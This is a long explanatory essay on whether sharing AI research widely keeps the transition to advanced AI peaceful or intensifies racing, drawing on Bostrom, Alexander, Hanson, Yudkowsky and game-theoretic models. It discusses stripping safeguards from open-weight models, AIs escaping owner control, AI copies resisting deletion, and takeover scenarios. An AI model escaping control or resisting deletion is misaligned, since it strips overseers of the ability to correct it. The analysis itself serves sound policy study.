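# Does spreading AI research widely make the transition to advanced AI peaceful, or does it intensify racing between developers?

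## What it means to spread AI research, and how the dispute began

People who build and study AI disagree about what would happen if developers shared their research widely during the transition to advanced AI. The transition is the period when AI goes from assisting people to outperforming them at most work, including AI research. Some expect sharing to keep the peace, because no developer could dominate and all would do better by trading than by fighting. Others expect it to intensify racing, because it would make rivals equally capable and leave none of them time for safety.

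### What developers can share

Openness means making AI work available to outsiders, and a developer can do that in several ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a paper of 2017, describes it as a vector: a list of separate quantities, each of which can be high or low whatever the others are. The main ones, with an example of each:

- Published science. When Bostrom wrote, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it on preprint servers.
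- Code. The same four companies gave away software platforms on which outsiders could build machine-learning systems of their own.
- Data. A lab can release the labelled photographs from which its image classifier learned.
- Model weights, the numbers inside a model that training sets. A developer that posts them for download has released an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can run, whether or not the data and code come with it.
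- Safety methods. A lab that catches its own model cheating can publish the test that exposed it.
- Capabilities. A lab can announce what its best unreleased system does and when it expects the next one.
- Plans, including goals and governance. A company can name the members of its ethics board.

These differ a good deal in how much they reveal. Viktoriya Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, classed papers, data and code as technical information, and goals, forecasts and the make-up of ethics boards as strategic information. She thought papers much less dangerous than code, because hard-to-tune settings and differences between computers often prevent readers from reproducing the results of a paper on neural networks. A developer could also publish only the code that specifies a system's goal, so that the public can check it, and withhold the code that pursues that goal. Anyone who downloads a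 model's weights gets a finished model without paying to train it, but learns less about how to build the next one than they would from a good paper.

Bostrom uses "openness" without qualification to mean releasing code and publishing ideas continuously and as promptly as practicable, so a lab that publishes everything two years late is open only in a weaker sense. He pictured maximum openness as webcams and microphones left running so that outsiders could follow research conversations and management meetings, and no large lab came near that.

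Giving people an AI product is different from giving them the research behind it. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) distinguish four meanings of "democratising" AI: spreading its use, its development, its profits, or its governance. They warn that these goals sometimes conflict. A free chatbot spreads use, but its users cannot build a rival from it, and the company can switch it off. Paying every citizen a dividend from an AI company's earnings would spread profits but not know-how. The dispute over racing mostly concerns development, because that determines who can catch up with whom.

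### Two problems that any policy has to face

Bostrom judges openness by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. A satnav that sends a lorry down a footpath because the footpath is shorter is a small example of this problem. The political problem is how to ensure that the people or institutions that AI empowers use it for the common good. A system that does exactly what a dictator wants solves the control problem but makes the political problem worse. Good intentions do little to prevent harm if a system's owners cannot stop it.

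OpenAI's founders argued mainly about who would control AI, while their critics replied that perhaps nobody would. A policy can help with one of these problems and worsen the other, which explains much of why the two sides talked past each other.

### Races, leads and equilibria

In this report, a race is a competition in which developers gain from arriving first and can arrive sooner by accepting more risk. Two newspapers chasing the same story are in a race because each wants to print first and can print sooner by checking less. The lead is how far the front-runner is ahead of the next competitor, in time or in capability. An editor whose rival is a day behind has time to call a second source, but might not dare to if the rival were ten minutes behind. A decisive lead, called a "decisive strategic advantage" in the literature, is one large enough for its holder to impose its will on everyone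 else.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose a village has two bakeries, and each earns 100 a week if both close on Sundays. If one opens alone, it earns 120 and the other earns 70. If both open, they split the Sunday trade, pay extra wages and earn 85 each.

| | Second bakery closes | Second bakery opens |
|---|---|---|
| **First bakery closes** | 100 each | 70 for the first, 120 for the second |
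| **First bakery opens** | 120 for the first, 70 for the second | 85 each |

Opening together is an equilibrium, because a baker who then closes alone drops from 85 to 70. Closing together is not, since either baker can gain 20 by opening. So both bakers work Sundays and earn less than they would if both closed. Neither can fix this alone, but a law that shut every shop on Sundays would. Some equilibria are good for everyone. Where everybody drives on the right, no driver gains by moving to the left, and nobody wants to change the arrangement. The two camps in the openness dispute predict different equilibria among AI developers. One expects all developers to trade because none would benefit from attacking, while the other expects them all to hurry because none would benefit from pausing alone.

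Two more terms describe how power might be distributed after the transition to advanced AI. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making body at the top, able to solve global coordination problems. In a multipolar outcome, several independent actors hold advanced AI of comparable strength. If four fishing villages share a lake and one council sets the catch for all of them, the council is like a singleton, whether the villagers elected it or a strongman appointed it. If each village sets its own catch, the lake is multipolar, and overfishing is hard to stop. Bostrom distinguishes a singleton from a takeover by a small group, because a person can fear the takeover and still want a singleton. He expects openness to make both less likely, so sharing research widely to prevent tyranny may also make worldwide agreement harder.

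### OpenAI's case for wide distribution

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up funder Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman thought that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. A month later he proposed a lab that would use AI for individual empowerment, which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Altman therefore wanted both to beat Google and to spread the technology before the lab had a name.

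OpenAI (2015) announced itself on 11 December as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges. Its founders said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. They wanted AI to be an extension of individual human wills and, in the wording on the company's site today, "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Ariel Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the text on the day of its release with a different ending, "as is possible safely", as did MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) a day later. The qualifier fits what the founders had discussed in private. In November, Altman had suggested bylaws requiring the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might endanger humanity.

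The founders spoke more openly in interviews. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy, in a remark that Bostrom quotes, that "the best defense against the misuse of AI" was to give it to as many people as possible, because then no small set of people could have a superpower that others lacked. Levy asked whether that would also arm a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise restrain the occasional bad actor. If there were instead a single AI vastly stronger than anything else, he said, nothing could restrain it if it went wrong. Musk made the point again at the Code Conference. According to Fox Business' *Musk Issues Warning About 'Super AI'*, he warned of AI power in the hands of a despot and hoped to link that power to everyone's will instead.

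The case assumes that AI will obey whoever holds it and that the well-behaved majority can stop an attack once someone launches it. Neither man defended these assumptions at length. Bostrom gives an example in which the second fails, an engineered microorganism that is cheap to make and ruinously expensive to protect against. In that situation, a well-behaved majority helps little, and each additional holder of the technology adds to the danger.

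### Alexander's objection

Six days after the announcement, the blogger Scott Alexander published the best-known reply, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on Slate Star Codex. It opens with a parable set in 1920. Some far-sighted people fear that one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb, so they invent a bomb that anyone can make from the parts of a Model T engine, and they post the instructions to every household. But a builder who makes a mistake destroys the hemisphere. This prevents a monopoly, but both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

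The underlying argument replaces Dr. Evil with Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good tests an AI until confident that it is safe. Dr. Amoral skips the testing, and so wins if the two are evenly matched. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would understand the stakes and join Dr. Good, who would then have enough of a lead to do the testing. Publication removes that lead. Dr. Good may discover the principles and wisely refrain from running the system, but Dr. Amoral can download the plans and run it, so the most careless person with access sets the pace for everyone.

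Slate Star Codex argued that openness is dangerous if two conditions hold. One is a "hard takeoff", a jump so abrupt that a system about as clever as a cow in January is far smarter than humans in February. The other is that the control problem is difficult. Alexander granted that if AI instead improves slowly and stays easy to steer, there will probably be many systems of roughly equal strength, and OpenAI's approach makes the most sense. But he thought the harm it would prevent was too mild to justify the risk. He pointed out that governments break up or regulate companies that become too powerful, that Microsoft's dominance did not last, and that the United States mostly did not press its advantage when it alone had nuclear weapons. He argued that a company could outgrow its government only by moving too fast for anyone to react, and in that case the takeoff is fast and openness is dangerous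 anyway. This argument leaves out the possibility that a company with a steadily growing advantage slowly wins over the officials who ought to restrain it.

Bill Hibbard (2016) answered Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted overwhelming public opinion in favour of transparency and against secret, large-scale AI projects, and he linked takeoff speed to the amount of computing the first human-level AI would require. The story of the two doctors leaves out this computing requirement, but plans are of limited use to a Dr. Amoral who cannot afford the machines. Another early essay, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, focused on the leading labs rather than reckless strangers. It argued that a credible close competitor made DeepMind, Google's AI lab, more dangerous, and that OpenAI's published results would help create more competitors, perhaps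 with less interest in safety.

### "Less open"

Alexander's post reached OpenAI's founders through Demis Hassabis, the head of their chief rival, DeepMind. On 2 January 2016 he sent it to Musk with a note that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for safety and might increase the risk to the world. Musk passed the message on, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied within the hour. He fairly restated the argument that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything makes things easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware. Sutskever wrote that as AI came closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy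 for the time being, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup". Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from court records.

So three weeks after the launch, two of the founders had accepted that the case for publishing research would expire. Sutskever's reason for publishing in the meantime was hiring, not a balance of power. He also promised wide distribution of the fruits of the research rather than the research itself, which in the terms of Seger and colleagues is a shift from development to use and profits. OpenAI made the same shift on an early mission page, from when it had 60 researchers and engineers, where it said it would spread the *benefits* of artificial general intelligence as widely and evenly as possible. The email became public when Musk sued. OpenAI (2024) quoted it to show that Musk had understood that the mission did not imply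 open-sourcing such a system, and pointed to the free version of its product as a way of spreading the benefits. A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

As of December 2026, the strongest models are closed, and the leading labs hold some that they have not released at all. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the closed ones. AI has not gone from cow-level to superhuman intelligence within a month, so one of Alexander's conditions was not met in the past decade, though it could still be met in the next. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* still uses the founders' original language. It calls for distributing superintelligence widely instead of centralising it, and for letting every person direct it.

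### What each side has to show

Both sides start from the same claim, that sharing research brings developers closer together. They part over what near-equals then do. Those who expect peace need all of the following to hold:

1. Shared research keeps developers close even when they differ in computing power and data.
2. Among close competitors, nobody gains a decisive lead.
3. Developers without a decisive lead do better by bargaining than by fighting, and trust one another enough to keep the bargain.
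4. Their systems obey them. A treaty between people who have lost control of their AI settles very little.

Those who expect racing need a different set:

1. Sharing levels the field, or speeds up the whole of it.
2. Arriving first is worth so much that developers will accept extra danger to manage it.
3. Safety costs time or performance, so whoever stops to work on it falls behind.
4. A developer with a comfortable lead would spend it on safety, and rivals would let it. If the front-runner would use the time to dominate instead, or if its rivals would attack before the lead became decisive, then closing the gap sacrifices much less than Alexander supposed.

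## How wide access could make trade pay better than domination

Wide access to AI research could favor peace by making it harder for any one group to dominate. If every developer can read the same research, differences in know-how shrink, and the main differences left are in computing power and data. More groups could then run AI that is close to the best, and none could expect to beat all the others outright. An attacker would have to spend heavily on a fight with an uncertain result. Each group would therefore do best by trading for what it wants instead of trying to seize it, and peace would hold even if nobody were especially kind.

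### Who makes the argument

The economist Robin Hanson gave one of the fullest early statements of this argument in a 2008 online debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expected the first self-improving AI to be able to take over the world. In a comment under Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains*, Hanson asked why one AI's innovations would not soon spread to the others, and why even an unfriendly AI would not use them "to trade, instead of war". He pointed out that early humans could not pass their better brains to chimpanzees, so that innovation spread only as humans themselves spread. Among humans, though, ideas spread through imitation and talk, which limits how much the first people to have an idea gain over everyone else. Hanson saw no obvious barrier that would make AI innovations spread more like better brains than like ideas.

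Hanson also thought that futurists overrate self-sufficiency. They imagine space colonies that make everything they need, or a small research team that grows faster than the rest of the world using only its own discoveries. He wrote that small isolated groups become more capable over time, but small groups that trade do too, and they stay far ahead. On this view, a developer that fought everyone would lose the suppliers that made it strong.

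Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reaches a similar conclusion by considering the pace of AI progress. He expects weaker AI to transform the economy before the most powerful AI arrives, because a worse version of a technology is usually easier to build and still valuable. The leading developer would then have rivals close behind it. It would also need them, because a company that sells its technology can buy chips and other companies' inventions, while one that hoards its technology has only its own inventions to use. But Christiano expects companies to keep secrets and charge for access to them, so his argument supports a world without a dominant developer but gives no particular reason to publish research.

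Defenders of open development worry more about the consequences of restricting access. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay from the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, warns of a society in which only groups rich enough to train the best models, or unscrupulous enough to steal them, can use them. It argues that such groups could become more powerful than any state, and that large differences in power have led to violence and the subservience of whole societies in the past. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) accepts that many lab leaders are thoughtful but says good intentions "are not a governance system". His example is Anthropic, which altered a model's behaviour without telling users, then reversed course after researchers criticised it. Konwinski objected less to the decision than to the company's assumption that the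 decision was its to make.

An article in Lawfare makes a similar case for governments. It argues that the United States and China would both be better off if they obtained transformative AI at the same moment, because the existing balance of power would survive. It proposes that the two countries jointly found and run the best AI laboratory in the world. They would then be sharing research with each other, but could still keep it strictly secret from everyone else.

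### What a model of war says about equal strength

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should be some settlement that leaves both better off than fighting would. Political scientists therefore ask why the two sides sometimes fail to reach one. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, applies this standard approach to AI, drawing on a 1995 article by James Fearon.

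Suppose two developers, A and B, dispute something worth 100, and a fight would destroy 20 of it and leave the winner with the remaining 80. If A has a chance *p* of winning, A expects 80*p* from fighting and B expects 80(1 − *p*). A prefers any settlement that gives it at least 80*p*, and B prefers any that leaves it at least 80(1 − *p*), so the peaceful splits are those that give A between 80*p* and 80*p* + 20.

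| A's chance of winning | A expects from war | B expects from war | Shares for A that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| 70% | 56 | 24 | 56 to 76 |
| 90% | 72 | 8 | 72 to 92 |
| 99% | 79.2 | 0.8 | 79.2 to 99.2 |

The range is 20 wide in every row because the gains from peace come entirely from the 20 that war would destroy. Making developers equally strong changes who gets what, but doesn't add to those gains. A developer with almost no chance of winning can still have peace if it hands over nearly everything. People who favour wide access would presumably dislike that peace because it is unfair, but that doesn't show that levelling developers makes them peaceful.

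The claim could still hold if wars between equals last longer and destroy more. Suppose two sides are dividing a prize of 100, and war would destroy 50 of it if they are equals but only 5 if one is much stronger. The range of divisions that both would accept instead of war is then 50 wide for the equals and 5 wide for the unequal pair. A wider range makes peace more likely to survive when the sides misjudge their chances. If war destroys 20, for example, and A puts its chance of winning at 70% while B puts its own at 60%, A insists on 56 and B on 48. Those demands add up to 104, so no division of 100 satisfies both. Peace is possible in this case only if the two estimates sum to 125% or less. If war destroys 50, they can sum to 200%, so even two developers each certain of victory would do no worse by splitting the prize evenly than by fighting. If war destroys 5, the two sides fight when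 their estimates sum to more than about 105%.

Parity between developers is useful if it makes war ruinous, but it might not, because two equally matched developers could each hope to win with a fast cyberattack that does very little damage.

Trade is another way to rescue the argument. If peaceful exchange would raise the total from 100 to 130, the range grows from 20 to 50. Yudkowsky doubted that a very advanced AI would find trade worth much. He gave an unfriendly AI with a decisive lead a payoff of 10 for sharing technology and trading, and 1,000 for taking over the universe. His earlier *Surprised by Brains* includes an imaginary sceptic who argues that humans would trade with chimpanzees because of comparative advantage, the economists' rule that two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. The reply is that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee takes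 more effort than anything the chimpanzee could give back is worth. A leader far enough ahead would likewise have too little to gain from trading with its neighbours. Keeping them worth trading with is probably the most valuable thing that wide access could do for peace, and it is a better argument for wide access than the claim that equals have more to gain from a settlement.

Fearon offered three reasons why rational parties go to war. They may hold private information and have reasons to misstate it, they may be unable to commit to a deal, or they may be fighting over something they cannot divide. Clifton thinks the last is the least plausible, because the parties can use a lottery. If a territory is worth 100, A has a 60% chance of winning it, and war costs each side 10, then war gives A an expected 50 and B an expected 30. A lottery with the same odds gives them 60 and 40. But they must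 still agree on the odds, which private information can prevent, and commit to honouring the result.

Openness can make rivals less likely to reach the deadlock at 104 by letting them know what each other's systems can do. Neither side has to release code or weights for this, so even a quite secretive lab could provide this benefit. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, expects that more common knowledge about frontier capabilities would probably make war less likely, but adds that a country might also learn something that alarms it.

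### Whether developers stay level

Yudkowsky sorted possible technologies into three landscapes. In a smooth one, no developer can take over even if all of them keep their work secret. In a somewhat steep one, a developer that keeps its discoveries secret pulls ahead by compound growth and dominates, but if everyone shares, the leader controls too little of the total progress to do so. In one with cliffs, one more discovery is enough to let its finder take over, even if everyone shared all earlier work. Sharing therefore prevents domination only in the steep landscape, and Yudkowsky put AI in the one with cliffs.

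Hanson's answer was that minds are like cities. New York works because of many details that took a long time to get right, so nobody expects a theorist to suddenly discover the mathematics of cities and build a town that outcompetes all others. He expected AI to improve in the same piecemeal way.

Progress so far looks more like what Hanson describes, at least for the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts that gap at roughly one year, on an index that combines 39 benchmarks. The November update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says it is less than a year and shrinking, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is several months. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* quotes a forecast that the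 gap would widen because the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances, and answers that the forecast is not holding up well. This supports the idea that parity lasts, but gives less support to the idea that openness causes it, since the followers kept up while the leaders published less.

There is also a free-rider problem. Imagine ten labs that each make ten discoveries a year, nine of which publish everything while one publishes nothing. After a year the secretive lab can use all 100 discoveries and each of the others can use 90. After three years it is 300 against 270. The hoarder stays ahead although it does only a tenth of the research. Yudkowsky described a participant leaving the sharing pact and watching everyone else's open progress while it builds up private advantages. In 2019 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used a model of this kind to argue that even a gradual takeoff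 could hand one project a decisive lead. A few months later he decided that a key argument in the post was "importantly flawed", and *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains the mistake and offers an improved version. (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage.)

Christiano replied that a developer that hoards its discoveries would go broke. It would earn nothing from them, be unable to license what other companies keep private, and fall behind in computing power. Kokotajlo answered that investors or a rich parent company can fund a project for years, and that a government could fund one for longer by taxing everyone else. Christiano conceded that a major world power might pull ahead this way. So the free-rider problem seems fairly manageable among companies that need revenue, but much worse when a government funds the project.

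Equal access to ideas can also leave developers very unequal. Bostrom points out that if everyone has the same algorithms, influence depends on computing power, which money buys, so governments and rich companies would keep about the position they hold now. He thinks a company is less likely to corner the world's computers than to stumble on a crucial algorithm in secret, so openness does guard against a surprise takeover by a lab. But if hardware is plentiful and one last idea is missing, openness would make capture by a small group more likely, which is the opposite of what OpenAI's founders hoped for. In a closed world a lab would have to make every discovery itself, which gives large organisations an advantage out of proportion to their size, whereas in an open world a handful of people could add the final insight to shared knowledge and win.

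### Who enforces the bargain

Bostrom describes a hopeful scenario in which many AIs have different goals, none can seize control alone or in a coalition, and they compete to offer people good deals, much as companies compete for customers and investors. But companies behave this way under a state that can punish them. Without one, he suggests, a closer comparison is 17th-century Europe, with the AIs as the strong states and human populations as small principalities that hope to survive by attaching themselves to whichever coalition wins.

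Hanson took the legal order more or less for granted. He wrote that most conflict in modern society happens inside systems of peace and property, where winners rarely hurt others much by spending their gains. He worried that people would persuade themselves to abandon those systems, because if one large group believes it is in a total war over a technology, that belief makes the war real and the other groups have to respond.

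A game called the stag hunt captures this. Clifton gives it the following payoffs, with the choices here relabelled for two developers:

| | B keeps the bargain | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the bargain** | 3 each | 0 for A, 2 for B |
| **A breaks it** | 2 for A, 0 for B | 1 each |

The bargain has two Nash equilibria. In one, both developers keep it, because a developer that breaks it alone drops from 3 to 2. In the other, both break it, because a developer that keeps it alone drops from 1 to 0. Which equilibrium they reach depends on trust. If A thinks that B will keep the bargain with probability *q*, keeping it is worth 3*q* to A and breaking it is worth 1 + *q*, so keeping it is better only when *q* is above one half. When asked what he would do if he knew that he was in a total war, Hanson said that he would fight, which is the better choice in the table for anyone who expects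 betrayal.

Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong game. In his version, betrayal is worth 1,000 and trade is worth 10, so a selfish player would reject the bargain however much it trusted the other side. Wide access may hold the reward for betrayal near 2 if everyone has the same tools and can retaliate. Yudkowsky also raised a practical difficulty, using the example of uploads, which are human minds running on computers. A team that publishes its method for faster uploads has to trust that no partner is withholding a trick that runs them ten times faster still, because what partners publish doesn't show what they have kept secret.

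The problem is harder between countries, because there is no court above them. Delaney writes that if a country could somehow guarantee to share the abundance from its AI and not trample others, other countries would find this very attractive compared with risking nuclear war. But without credible commitments, countries have limited reason to trust each other, and Delaney ended up thinking war was more likely than previously thought. A country that expects to be much weaker next year may also be tempted to strike first.

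AI might make promises easier to keep. Clifton notes that AI systems may be able to inspect one another's workings or bind themselves in ways that people cannot. He adds that in human societies, better means of commitment, such as enforceable contracts, seem to have brought large gains from trade. The Treaty on Open Skies, under which members let one another fly over their territory to watch military activity, is an older attempt at mutual inspection. But an AI that can make binding promises can also make threats it is bound to carry out. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to throw away the steering wheel wins, unless both do it at once. Developers could similarly rush to make threats that they cannot take back.

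Enforcement therefore seems reasonably secure among companies in one country, as long as the government remains stronger than they are, but it is still mostly an aspiration among governments.

### Many holders and one cheap weapon

So far there have been few parties, but wide access may mean thousands, and the balance of power would then have to restrain every one of them. If each of *n* holders of the technology independently has a chance *q* of misusing it catastrophically in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

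| Holders | Yearly chance for each | At least one in a year | At least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000, with defences that stop 99 attempts in 100 | 0.001% | 1% | 10% |

The 0.1% figure is invented, but the pattern does not depend on it. Bostrom's engineered microbe belongs in the middle row. He adds that such a weapon could also come from cyberwarfare, drones, nanotechnology or something nobody has thought of. If people keep inventing things without solving the world's coordination problems, they are betting that no invention will favour attack too strongly.

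Some holders are more dangerous than others. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes that serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial resources and expertise, which concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors. The forum thread *Some thoughts on open-source AI* suggests that it is easy to worry too much about terrorists, and that a more central risk is a state such as North Korea becoming able to kill billions. If only 30 actors could cause such a catastrophe, and each had a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one would is about 3% a year. That is far below 63% but still worrying. The cost of running a model of any given ability has been falling, so the number of capable holders may grow.

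The bottom row of the table represents the hope that widely held AI strengthens defence. If defenders stop 99 attempts in 100, a thousand holders are no more dangerous than ten were without defences. Some people who make this case do not want maximum openness. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* is neutral on open-weight models, which it estimates are about six months behind the closed frontier. If closed AI is safe and open AI turns out to be dangerous, the closed systems have those six months to warn people and prepare, and it expects the balance to favour defenders even afterwards. This argument relies on the lead, which would disappear if the front-runners shared everything at once, because attackers and defenders would then start at the same time.

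The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays on AI and power, argues that society should build defences against catastrophe because they would make it safe to decentralise AI. Fear of catastrophe drives proposals to lock AI down or put it in a few hands, so technology that removes the threat also removes the excuse for those proposals. Some defences can work outside the model, since a person with a dangerous recipe still has to obtain the ingredients. CFG's *can open weight models ever be safe* suggests stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, an exchange of intelligence between security agencies and AI safety institutes, and release in tiers.

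How well this works probably depends on the weapon. Software defenders can use the same model as attackers to find holes first, then send fixes to millions of machines. Human bodies can't be updated this way, and *Some thoughts on open-source AI* calls them a roughly fixed and very vulnerable target. It expects attack to pull well ahead of defence in the long run, even if infrastructure keeps up. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has argued for open models on balance-of-power grounds, but Open Forum's *Balance of terror* points out that he exempted biological threats. It infers that the strategy is also unreliable against nearer dangers such as cyberattacks. That inference seems too quick, given how differently patches and vaccines spread. But by making the exemption, Zuckerberg still concedes that a balance of power doesn't protect against at least one kind of weapon.

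### What is known about misuse of open models

Evidence on actual misuse is limited. *International AI Safety Report 2025* reports that analysts have found many open-weight models fine-tuned to perform harmful tasks or disable safeguards. The 2026 edition confirms that retraining on harmful examples can remove a model's protections. It also describes a more reassuring case, in which OpenAI deliberately fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss models for harm before release and reported that the altered versions did not reach its high-capability thresholds. It is still uncertain how well such protections would withstand real attackers.

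Part of the trouble is that nobody can monitor how people use a model once its weights are public. A company that offers its model only through its own servers can screen requests and ban customers. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a developer that releases the weights can no longer see or trace what people use the model for, and no one can ensure that AI-generated text and images carry labels. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) counts decentralised power among the benefits of open weights and loss of control among the drawbacks, since a determined user can secretly remove the safeguards. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), researchers still have to develop methods for tracking the real-world use of released models. In his newsletter, Jack Clark reports a laboratory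 demonstration of a computer worm that runs an open-weight model on the machines it infects, so no vendor could cut it off.

Safeguards are easy to remove, and people do remove them. How often this leads to serious harm is unknown. A low count of known cases would be weak evidence of safety, because developers can no longer track the copies. Nobody yet has a measured figure to replace the 0.1% in the table.

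### Many AIs with the same flaw

The balance of power could also fail without a malicious human. Altman hoped that many AIs would restrain an occasional bad one. This works only if most of them remain under human control, and Bostrom gives two reasons for doubt. First, AIs may restrain one another without helping people, just as competition among modern humans did little to help other hominid species. Second, the AIs may all share the same flaws. If labs build on the same published code or fine-tune the same downloaded model, they copy its defects along with its abilities.

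Suppose five AIs each have a 10% chance of escaping their owner's control. If the failures are independent, the chance that three or more escape, outnumbering those still under control, is about 0.9%. If all five descend from one template and the fault lies in the template, the chance is 10%, the same as for a single AI. A fault in a downloaded model is also harder to repair than one in a hosted service, because each owner has to install the correction.

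Asking the AIs to check one another has the same problem. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that using AI to verify AI produces false confidence as "correlated blind spots propagate". Even systems that work properly on their own can produce bad results when they interact. Bostrom mentions the Flash Crash of 2010, when interactions between fairly simple trading programs sent American share prices plunging. More capable systems that plan and coordinate could make the whole arrangement fail in new ways.

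A decent reply to the worry about shared flaws is that more people can look for them in an open model. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* describes open models as very valuable for alignment research and as key to progress on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Keeping models closed wouldn't guarantee variety either, since a single dominant developer might make AIs that are even more alike. Bostrom accepts that the net effect of openness on diversity is ambiguous. He also considers whether identical designs with different goals might be diverse enough, since rival owners would naturally give their AIs different tasks. That might keep a balance between the owners, but it wouldn't help much if the shared flaw is that the AIs stop doing what their owners ask.

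If having a variety of AIs makes people safer, a single developer could deliberately build different AIs and match their strengths, while competitors sharing a code base would get variety only by luck.

### Whether one decision-maker would be better

These difficulties are the main argument for a singleton, a world authority that could forbid the cheap weapon everywhere and would have no neighbour to fear. Yudkowsky found the alternative "obviously abhorrent". If many parties can each attack any other, they spend enormous resources on defence and deterrence and race to grab whatever nobody owns yet. Nothing stops one of them from torturing captive digital minds in private. He argued that any future that successfully prohibits slavery must have some way to stop people from doing certain things with their own computers.

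Bostrom also worries about digital workers, meaning AI minds that do jobs and may be capable of suffering. Suppose one earns its owner 10 an hour and costs 4 an hour in electricity and hardware. The owner and every competitor copy it until the extra supply pushes earnings down to 4. An owner who then lets each worker rest for a quarter of the time still pays 4 but takes in 3, and goes out of business. Competition can therefore make the workers labour without pause even if no owner is cruel. A country could pass a law to protect them, but software moves more easily than people do, and the work would go to a country without the law. Preventing this takes agreement among nearly everyone, which a world of many independent AI owners would struggle to reach. Most of this worry depends on the workers having welfare, which is an open question in philosophy.

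Carl Shulman, another participant in the 2008 debate, made a related point against the peace argument. He imagined millions of copies of one programmer, Alice, whom their owner is about to delete because a rival's copies know a newer programming language. If the Alices resist, the owners of capital lose the secure property on which peaceful trade depends. If owners can make them accept deletion, somebody could use an equally obedient population to take over the world. Peace through trade would therefore need workers who are obedient enough to respect property but who, for some reason, can't be used for conquest.

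Hanson agreed that a well-chosen singleton might be desirable, but he was wary of the total war that creating it might require. If a project announces a plan to take over, it sounds to everyone else like a declaration of war, and if the takeover turns out to be harder than expected, the announcement could bring on serious fighting for nothing. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* concedes that a world of many powers has many dangers, including constant attempts at takeover and bad situations that no one can escape on their own. It argues that people have examined these dangers much more closely than those of letting one organisation control AI. The title overstates how settled the matter is, but the complaint about uneven scrutiny is fair. When there are many powers, a bad decision by one can be survivable because the others carry on, a check that is missing when there is only one power.

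Clifton thinks that, at first sight, a single dominant actor would make conflict less likely, at least once it had become dominant, but notes that scholars of international relations have long disputed which distribution of power among states is safest.

Much also depends on the kind of singleton. Yudkowsky's examples include a federated world government with its own military, and a kind of constitution in software that people could change only by an 80% vote. Near-equal powers might agree to a much narrower authority, with inspectors, that bans a few weapons and sets minimum conditions for digital workers while leaving everything else to trade. Wide access gives more people a claim to a say in such an agreement, but it also increases the number of parties who must trust each other. Ten parties form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. Bostrom expects agreement to come more easily if few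 actors hold advanced AI at the start, and he is probably right about agreements that fail when one party stays out.

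## How competition between developers erodes safety

Even if wide access keeps developers peaceful once they have powerful AI, it may lead them to race while they are still building it. Close rivals may push one another to take fewer precautions, as Scott Alexander's story of Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral illustrates. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already described this pressure in a small mathematical model that can be used to work out how far safety falls and what makes it fall further.

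### A model of the race

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, its speed if it took no precautions, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

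Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and chooses a safety level of 0.8, so its score, capability minus safety, is 0.1. A weaker team with a capability of 0.7 chooses a safety level of 0.4, scores 0.3 and wins. The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, so it is 60% despite the stronger team's caution.

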